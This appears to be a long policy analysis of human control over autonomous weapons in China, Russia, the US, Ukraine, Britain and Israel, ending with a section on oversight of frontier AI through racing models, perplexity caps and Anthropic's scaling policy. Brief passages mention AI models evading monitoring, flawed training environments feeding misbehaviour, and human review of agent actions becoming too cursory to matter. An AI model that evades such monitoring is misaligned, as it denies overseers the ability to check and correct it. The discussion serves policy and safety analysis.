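Many of these authors distrusted the software, fearing that unreliable systems would kill civilians, hit friendly troops, or start or escalate a war. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* notes that some of the worry was about nuclear escalation. They also complained about the PLA's weak testing standards, poor data and sensors, and communications that might fail in a major war. These concerns are evidence against the view that the PLA is eager to hand its decisions to machines.

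But Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed problems, so they can't show how common such doubts are. Bresnick also doesn't claim that the writers influence policy. Many of the writers expected AI to speed up decisions and gradually remove people from the battlefield. Most important, they objected to untrustworthy software, not to machines making decisions. Better software would answer most of their objections, but not a party official's objection to losing control. Self-censorship probably makes the doubts look weaker than they are, since criticising the PLA's abilities can damage a career.

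It is hardest to establish what China has fielded. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), testimony to an American commission, described China's military use of AI as still "shrouded in secrecy". Procurement records offer some evidence. Shimabukuro (2026) summarises a March 2026 Foreign Affairs article by Bresnick and two co-authors, which counts more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests for proposals and nearly 3,000 contract awards in 2023 and 2024. The article concludes that the PLA has moved from slogans to real capabilities in command, targeting and unmanned systems, which is a more confident assessment than the journal articles of 2020 to 2022 gave.

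Contracts show what an army wants, but not whether a person approves its attacks. China paraded uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground robots through Beijing in September 2025, but the parade didn't show this either. More is known about Russia's practice because technicians have taken its drones apart. Nobody has comparable Chinese wreckage because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

Bresnick also suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the party's centralised decision-making could slow the PLA down by making it harder to use AI systems that advise commanders. An officer who must refer a decision to superiors gains little from software that answers in seconds.

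### What Russia says, writes and flies

Russian officials have pressed for more AI in the armed forces and for more Kremlin control over AI. In April 2025 Putin called for domestic AI in automated command systems. In November he proposed a national headquarters to direct the spread of AI, and in February 2026 he created a presidential commission on AI that includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the security service. Bondar, who traces these steps for CSIS, describes a political system that treats AI partly as a tool for the regime's survival. A draft law published in March 2026 would regulate civilian AI but exempt defence and security. At the UN, Russian diplomats accept human control as a principle but insist that each state decide what form it takes.

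Russia also has little doctrine on the subject, and the programme that sets its weapons priorities is classified. A month before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, described Russia's defence sector as captivated by AI and compared its plans with its capabilities. Autonomy in weapons and military decision-making was already a priority for modernisation. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* reports that the defence ministry wanted AI in drone control and swarms, and was also studying how to limit the harm AI could do in combat. Russian writers on the human role consider the psychological and mental limits of human decision-makers and the still modest role of automation. These limits are an argument for delegating to machines, so the debate does not start from a presumption that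 a person must decide.

The V2U, the drone that probably attacks without approval, seems to have lost its link to human operators gradually. Examples that Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, which could have linked them to a person, while those recovered in October and November had none. CSIS describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and struck together, and interprets this as a group decision by the machines. But V2Us captured a month or two later still carried modems, so somebody may have redirected the group, and the later drones without modems are better evidence that V2Us operate without human control.

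Most of the AI that Russia uses in bulk is simpler. The Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood drone, follows a moving object that an operator has locked on to, even if the signal fails. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined version in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Since 2021 the company Kronshtadt has advertised a more ambitious system, a large drone that would direct ten smaller ones, but CSIS found no sign that anyone has used such a swarm in combat. By August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

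### Whether the incentive reaches the single drone

A ruler fears losing control of weapons that could threaten the capital, start a war or bring on a nuclear exchange. Russia's V2U drone carries up to three kilograms of explosive, and the basic version has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. It can't be used to overthrow Putin, and the war it is used in is already under way. If its software picks the wrong target, the commander loses one cheap drone and civilians may die. CSIS reports that Russia kept developing the V2U despite the civilian casualties.

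Putin gathered AI policy into a commission that includes his security chief, but Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said he was fully satisfied with decentralised drone production, including assembly in garages. Volunteers and civilian engineers built the first Molniyas, and the state paid for mass production once soldiers had found them useful. This lets a small team remove a drone's modem when jamming makes it useless, without the Kremlin deciding anything about human control. Democracies are not plainly more restrained, since they also want to spare their soldiers. Ukraine sent autonomous drones to Bakhmut, and Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries, including the American one, have fielded autonomous weapons since the 1980s.

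Even for the highest-level decisions, the incentive to keep people involved varies. Russia is not on Horowitz's list of nuclear powers that have promised to keep AI out of key launch decisions. It has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that could in theory wait off an enemy coast for years, and Putin announced a test in October 2025. A person could still order the attack, but there would be no crew aboard to notice a mistake and hold back. Horowitz argues that states take such risks when they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, or when weaker conventional forces make them rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. On this account, Russia's military position relative to the United States matters as well as its type of regime.

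A ruler can also keep formal control of a decision while software shapes it. Horowitz told Schneider that he worries less about rogue drones than about senior leaders who trust AI advice too much, because the training and procedures that bind soldiers may not apply to them. This risk may be especially high for an autocrat, because if officers withhold bad news and units do not share what they know, the software works from poor information, as VRYAN did when KGB officers filled it with worthless reports.

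These incentives favour the sort of promise that Trump and Xi reportedly made in Shenzhen, at least in the version that covers only "major" military operations. Xi has his own reasons to want a person, preferably himself, to decide whether such an operation begins. Neither he nor Putin has an obvious reason of his own to want a person to approve each drone strike once it has begun. A rule requiring that approval would have to rely on officers who want predictable weapons, on fear of retaliation, or on pressure from abroad.

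## What states that promise human control do under pressure

Critics who think restraint is unstable predict that governments that have promised human control will drop the promise once a war or a rival's weapons make it a disadvantage. The United States, Ukraine, Britain and Israel have all said that people stay in charge of lethal force, and all four have since come under some pressure to relax that commitment.

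### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then US deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It requires the Pentagon to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the US government thinks no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to steer it or approve each target. A commander who studies an area and then sends autonomous drones into it can meet this requirement, much as General Perkins described with artillery, but would fail the ICRC's stricter test.

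The directive is stricter about procedure. The Pentagon must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again if its software changes, for instance through machine learning. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Some weapons also need a senior review, with approval from three top officials before development and three before use in the field. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need".

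Many people have mistaken the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons for a ban. Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version a moratorium, and Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that this misreading contributed to the creation of Stop Killer Robots. Some Pentagon leaders also misread the directive, treating its review process as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong".

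These mistakes probably made American forces more cautious than their written rules. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had ever triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Programme managers may have avoided any weapon that would need it, or they may have chosen weapons that were exempt or that they described as semi-autonomous. The public can't easily tell which explanation is right. In October 2023 the Pentagon would not say whether any weapon had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

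The January 2023 revision mostly clarified the old text. It now requires a review of an existing weapon if engineers add autonomous functions to it. It also dropped the senior review requirement for supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles, provided they shoot at equipment and not at people. Breaking Defense reported that this makes it easier to develop some armed robots.

### The changes of 2026

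On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. American law does not forbid autonomous weapons, so the phrase includes them.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused to remove contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the US government responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two legal powers.

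Courts have so far disagreed about whether the US government may label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The California ruling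 remained in effect, but the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse thinks the full appeals court will probably grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The dispute gives critics of human control only limited support. Anthropic's terms ruled out a whole category of use, so they were stricter than Directive 3000.09, and the government punished the company for keeping them. But in court the Pentagon argued over whether a supplier may limit how the armed forces use its software. A government that wanted a person to approve every strike could still object to a company having the power to enforce that rule.

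On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. It also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to make sure no company can disable or alter a system that troops depend on. Commanders stay responsible for the lawful use of AI. The memorandum requires systems to be controllable, meaning people can monitor them and take corrective action, but it does not repeat the directive's words about human judgement over force.

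The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a revised directive, although the Pentagon could have put some of its guidance in the classified annex that the memorandum also ordered.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon will propose a commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation does not come. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. If Legro is right about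 service cultures, the command may change policy more than any memorandum will.

### Whether officials cite rivals

American officials have cited rivals since long before 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior defence officials have said the United States "may be compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Trump's memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that competitors have used AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that any policy discussion has to include what adversaries are doing, "because we're going to have to be able to respond".

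Bondar and a colleague at CSIS, writing as outside analysts, welcomed the order to revise the directive and argued that the United States cannot match Russia's rate of learning "by deliberating". They want American forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, in their own exercises, where a mistake would do less harm than in a war. Their account of Russia's progress is inconsistent. They write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia is closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

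None of these people said that the United States should give up human control. A Pentagon official assured NOTUS that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and added that Directive 3000.09 maintains that an operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, so in 2026 the Pentagon was repeating Colonel Pelini's mistake to reassure the public. The word "critical" also leaves room for interpretation, as "major" did in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding.

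### The resistance in Congress

Members of Congress have been adding controls while the administration removes them. Under laws passed since 2023, the defence secretary must tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, report each year until 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed, and notify Congress of any waiver of the senior review. Under these laws, the Pentagon could relax the directive without telling the public, but not without telling the committees.

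The Trump memorandum prompted further action in Congress. A week after it, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a quick rewrite shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego (2026)). Several other Democrats introduced bills, and the Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee put much of their language into its draft of the 2027 defence bill.

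The draft would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the senior review into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer drop either alone. According to Liang, it would also make the standard more specific by requiring weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. The United States would keep these records to itself, but Gubrud and Altmann's scheme of sealed records would need records of this kind.

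The committee voted 18 to nine to send the bill to the full Senate. Senator Mark Kelly voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion price and the war with Iran, although it contains his provision on "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provision would in effect override the president's memorandum.

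That may overstate it. The draft still does not define how much judgement is appropriate, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. For testing, it relies on an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds. Horowitz is not very worried about the new directive because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he told NOTUS that Congress could usefully add a law making people central to decisions about force. No final act had appeared by early December.

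### Ukraine

Ukraine has been under far more pressure than the United States, because it is fighting for survival against an enemy that since February 2025 has probably been using drones that attack without human approval. Ukraine also never promised much. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine was nevertheless among the states reportedly willing to accept a new protocol in Geneva in November 2026.

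People still approve nearly all of Ukraine's strikes, though Ukraine has stopped asking for approval at least once, near Bakhmut. If the simplest form of the instability claim were right, Ukraine would have stopped asking as soon as it could. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and CSIS describes the usual mission as needing three to six people for one small drone, including a pilot, an operator watching the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. That gives Ukraine a strong reason to automate regardless of what Russia does.

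Ukraine may have kept human approval for at least two reasons, and the evidence does not show which is right. Its officers may want a person to decide, or the software may still be too poor to replace the crew. If the software is the reason, the approval step will go when the software improves. Drones that navigate and recognise targets by themselves are already routine, so the change needed to remove the commander is getting smaller. So far, Ukraine's experience shows only that an army can face a rival's first autonomous weapons for well over a year without abandoning human approval.

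### Britain and Israel

Britain kept its promise partly by defining autonomous weapons so narrowly that none existed. For years ministers said that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. But British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon could do. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition was out of step with those of other governments. In 2022 the defence ministry adopted a more usable rule, that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable. Like "appropriate" in the American directive, "context-appropriate" does not specify how much human involvement is required.

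Britain made one of its weapons less autonomous under the pressure of war. The Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile, designed to stop columns of Soviet-style tanks, could search an area with its own radar and pick out vehicles after launch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a person to choose the target, so in 2008 Britain began modifying the missile to follow a laser that the crew could point. The enemy there had no tanks or jammers, and killing civilians would have damaged the campaign. A war against Russia would reverse each of these conditions.

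Israel reportedly kept human approval of targets in Gaza but reduced it to a brief check. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers approved the names, but one said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to make their own checks.

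If the officers' account is right, Israel would have satisfied a rule that a person must approve each target, but Article 36 would still say that nobody had meaningful control. The pressure came from commanders who wanted more targets than their staff could examine, not from enemy technology, since Hamas had nothing comparable. Restraint among rivals would therefore not have prevented it.

### What voters would accept

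Governments might keep a rule that puts them at a military disadvantage if voters punished them for dropping it. Horowitz's 2016 survey experiments give some reason to doubt that Americans would, because their support for autonomous weapons rose when they learned that other countries were developing them. He gave randomly chosen groups different information about the weapons before asking their opinion, so that differences between the groups' answers would reflect the information. One experiment asked about developing the weapons and the other about using them. In the second, support also rose when the weapons would protect American troops.

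In *Army of None*, Scharre reports that about 48% of people given no context opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 14% were undecided. Among people who read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives and would protect troops, support was a 60% majority and opposition was about 27%.

Political scientists Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later ran a larger experiment on Americans, published in Security Studies as *Algorithmic Aversion?*, but did not repeat the question about rivals. In their experiment, opposition depended heavily on whether people believed the machine would make more mistakes than a human operator. Concern for human dignity had a weaker effect, and doubts about who would be responsible had no detectable effect. These results weaken the case for Rosert and Sauer's advice to build the campaign on dignity, at least in the United States.

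Both studies suggest that public opposition is weakest in the circumstances the critics describe, when a rival has the weapons and soldiers' lives depend on matching it. However, the studies measured survey answers rather than votes, and participants saw no pictures of a drone's mistakes. Opposition might grow after an accident that killed civilians or friendly troops. The deaths of schoolgirls in Minab gave American politicians a reason to ask for controls, although old data, not an autonomous weapon, reportedly caused that strike.

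### Abandonment, reinterpretation or a rule that was never strict

| State | What it professes | Reported practice | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Officials say a person is always in the loop; the president has ordered a rewrite to speed adoption | Never strict, with procedure now under threat |
| Ukraine | Open to a treaty, but calls autonomous drones inevitable | A person approves nearly every strike, with at least one exception | Practice stricter than policy |
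| Britain | No weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" | Once modified a missile so that crews could choose its target | Reinterpretation through definitions |
| Israel | People check every target | Officers reportedly gave some targets about 20 seconds | Kept in form, hollowed out in use |

None of the four states has openly renounced human control, so the strongest version of the instability claim fails here. But this is an easy test, because a government has no need to abandon a rule that lets it decide how much human judgement is appropriate. Critics can fairly argue that the wording is vague because its drafters foresaw the pressure. If so, competition had already shaped the rule in 2012, before any rival had such a weapon.

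The American case also shows that officials can be more cautious than their policy requires. For a decade, officials who misunderstood the directive avoided weapons it allowed. Better guidance reduced that caution in 2023, and a command that exists to field autonomous weapons will probably reduce it further. The fear of falling behind was enough to bring about these changes without a military defeat, which fits the version of the claim in which governments act on what they believe about their rivals.

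The revised directive will be a better test of the rule than anything officials have said so far. If the Pentagon keeps the phrase about human judgement but drops the senior review, or exempts more weapons from it, the rule will have lost the only part that ever required anyone to stop and question a weapon.

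## What the case shows about human oversight of advanced AI

Companies that build the most capable AI systems face a version of Frank Kendall's warning about tanks that wait for a person to fire. The fear is that a company that slows down to keep people in charge will lose to one that does not. Keeping people in charge of an AI system means they can understand what it is doing, check its work and stop it, even when it is helping to build its successor.

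Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading companies in the AI race. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He therefore argues for restraint only up to the point where a rival he distrusts might overtake.

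### A model in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the standard model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a skill level, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

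A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, and all choose the same *s*. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning is worth *e* × *s* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. The price is a more dangerous AI in the 1/*n* of cases where the team wins. Gain and price balance at

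*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*),

or at 1 if the formula gives more. So teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more. They take more precautions when skill decides the race more than risk-taking does.

If the teams know everyone's skill, the gap between the best two determines the outcome. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. If it were more careful, the second team would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake it. The table gives the average chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

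| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody's skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In its abstract, *Racing to the precipice* calls the effect of information surprising. The effect arises because a team that knows it is just behind has a good reason to gamble, and the leader then has to gamble too.

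The percentages depend on strong assumptions, so they are not forecasts. The first team to finish takes the whole prize. Each team chooses its precautions once, and no team can make an agreement, check on another or appeal to a government. All the teams agree about how dangerous the technology is, and precautions only slow them down. Amodei disputes that last assumption. He says good practices help Anthropic recruit, and that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. By his account, which rests on his own company's experience, those companies then take more interest in the practice.

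The model also covers only information about how close rivals are. The teams have no way to promise precautions and prove that they took them. Openness about safety measures could make a race less dangerous even if openness about who is ahead made it more dangerous.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, becomes relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for these limits because they think even a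 well-behaved system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control over the future, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same.

A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure for a limit on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from huge amounts of writing. A perplexity of four means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely next pieces of text, so a lower number is better. Researchers often use a closely related number, the pretraining loss.

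Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures to start the process. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the racing model, this kind of information raises the danger, but Pachocki judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, sets them out:

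- **It misses the second stage of training.** In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **A company can game it.** Changes to the training method can make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.
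- **It could push companies towards a riskier method.** If a cap covered only the first stage, they would put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

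Ivanov roughly estimates the first problem in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best ones (plausible range 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to them, and companies under a cap would have more reason to look for gains in other ways.

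An alternative is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape it. The definition hardest to evade would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave no room for safety research. They propose some exemptions and would rather restrict harmless work by mistake than miss work that makes AI more capable. The proposed ban on all small armed drones also errs toward restricting too much.

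### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic has already rewritten one promise because of what competitors might do. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set out which safeguards its models would need at each level of ability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, recounts that the company committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of the policy on 24 February.

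Anthropic explains the change in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot do the latter alone. It also says the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

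Its remaining promises about competitors concern "highly capable" models. These are, roughly, models that could replace all of its own researchers at up to five times the cost or less, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. An appendix covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
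- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall standard, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but may not delay.

The first promise resembles the choice of the leader in the racing model, who uses its lead to work on safety and can no longer do so when the lead disappears. None of the three promises covers the situation the critics of human control have in mind, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. If it goes ahead largely because others are already creating similar risks, it must publish its reasoning about competitors, and both its board and the trust that helps govern the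 company must approve.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises the company for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. The older policy did allow Anthropic to revise its promises if other developers made no similar ones. The company moved from something close to the landmine treaty's "never under any circumstances" towards a rule that applies only among those who keep it. Like Russia's neighbours, Anthropic acted on how it expected rivals to behave, and it announced the change in advance. But those states had to give six months' notice before leaving the treaty, while Anthropic can change its policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust, as long as it publishes the new text by the day it takes effect.

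A promise that depends on what competitors do also requires evidence about them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own risk staff have. If competitors did the same, each could learn about the others' precautions, which is the information missing from the racing model.

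### Promising not to use a decisive lead

A government that expects to win the race to advanced AI may need to reassure its rivals that it won't use its lead against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this. They worry that a rival might attack first if it expected AI to give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way everywhere and indefinitely. That belief could cause a war even if no such advantage is possible.

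Talk costs nothing, so they look for costly signals, which reveal a state's intentions or change its incentives. They describe four kinds:

- **Tying hands.** The state pays only if it breaks its word, for example through the disgrace of abandoning a public pledge.
- **Sunk costs.** It pays now, whatever it does later.
- **Instalment costs.** It pays later, whatever it does.
- **Reducible costs.** It pays now and recovers the money by keeping its word, for example by leaving assets in escrow.

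Sunk and instalment costs work badly here because a state that secretly means to dominate others gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it will pay them too and wait. Escrow works better because a state that breaks its promise loses its deposit. If domination would be worth 100 to the aggressive state and it has deposited 150, it will keep its promise.

Two problems remain, one of which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. If AI makes the prize worth 1,000, the deposit of 150 no longer deters, and a state that dominates everyone may not care what others think of it. The other is the type shift problem. Leaders change, and the same leaders may want more once they can have it, so a sincere promise today is weak evidence of how whoever later holds the power will act. The American directive on autonomous weapons has the second problem, because each administration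 can rewrite it. It has much less of the first, because an army with drones still has to face the same enemies next year.

The power shift problem also undermines restraint in repeated games, because a decisive advantage would leave nobody able to retaliate.

Patell and Guest think restraint is more practical when rivals are unsure. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy others. The combined danger is 6%. If American signals halve the last figure, the combined danger falls to 3%, which might be low enough to make an attack look foolish.

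Another possible safeguard is a guarantee that would make domination impossible, such as AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. The rival would have to verify that the systems it knows about behave this way and that no others exist. The second check might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. The guarantee would also have to cover every new system that the AI helped to build, and weapons that came out of ordinary research.

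### The two races compared

| Feature | Autonomous weapons | Most capable AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Dozens of states, and armed groups | A few leading companies, mainly in two countries, with others following |
| Visibility of a breach | Seldom visible to outsiders | Hidden inside the company, but staff and embedded evaluators can see it |
| Who suffers if control fails | Mostly the people attacked, sometimes the army's own side | Potentially everyone, including the developer |
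| Cost of waiting for a person | Possibly the attack or the battle | Time and revenue, possibly a lasting lead |
| Speed of change | Armies adapt from month to month | New models within months, and faster if AI does the research |
| Inputs to inspect | Cheap parts and software | Large stocks of chips and data centres |
| Who can enforce a rule | Nobody above the states | Governments over companies, nobody above the states |

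The difference in who suffers from carelessness changes the payoffs most. An army that deploys a drone carelessly mostly endangers other people. A company that loses control of a very capable AI could be among the victims, so it gains less from winning the race by being careless. That moves the game from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a similar point against Amodei, asking why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide everything.

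But shared harm alone does not end the race. In the racing model, a disaster ruins every team equally, yet two bitter rivals still accept a 50% chance of one. The danger also deters only teams that believe in it. If one company trusts its own methods and considers only its competitors' unsafe, it will think the race is worth winning, and its confidence will push the others to hurry.

Computing power is the other large difference. A drone's software needs few chips, but training a leading AI model takes so many that outsiders might be able to count them. Counting chips also reveals less than reading a weapon's code, so a government could allow more inspection before its secrets were at risk. But a chip count doesn't reveal how the chips are being used. The same data centre can test safeguards or train a stronger model, much as the same drone can attack with or without approval. Kaplan's examples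 show how much a company can gain without lowering the number that others are watching.

### What carries over from weapons

The record of weapons policy suggests that people can stay formally in charge while their checks become too brief to matter. An engineer who approves an AI agent's proposed actions is in a similar position to the Israeli officer who reportedly gave each target 20 seconds. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds over each action can check 960 in an eight-hour day. If a company's agents took 100,000 important actions a day, it would need more than a hundred reviewers, and more each time the agents got faster. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI analyse the logs, so people would increasingly supervise the AI that does the checking.

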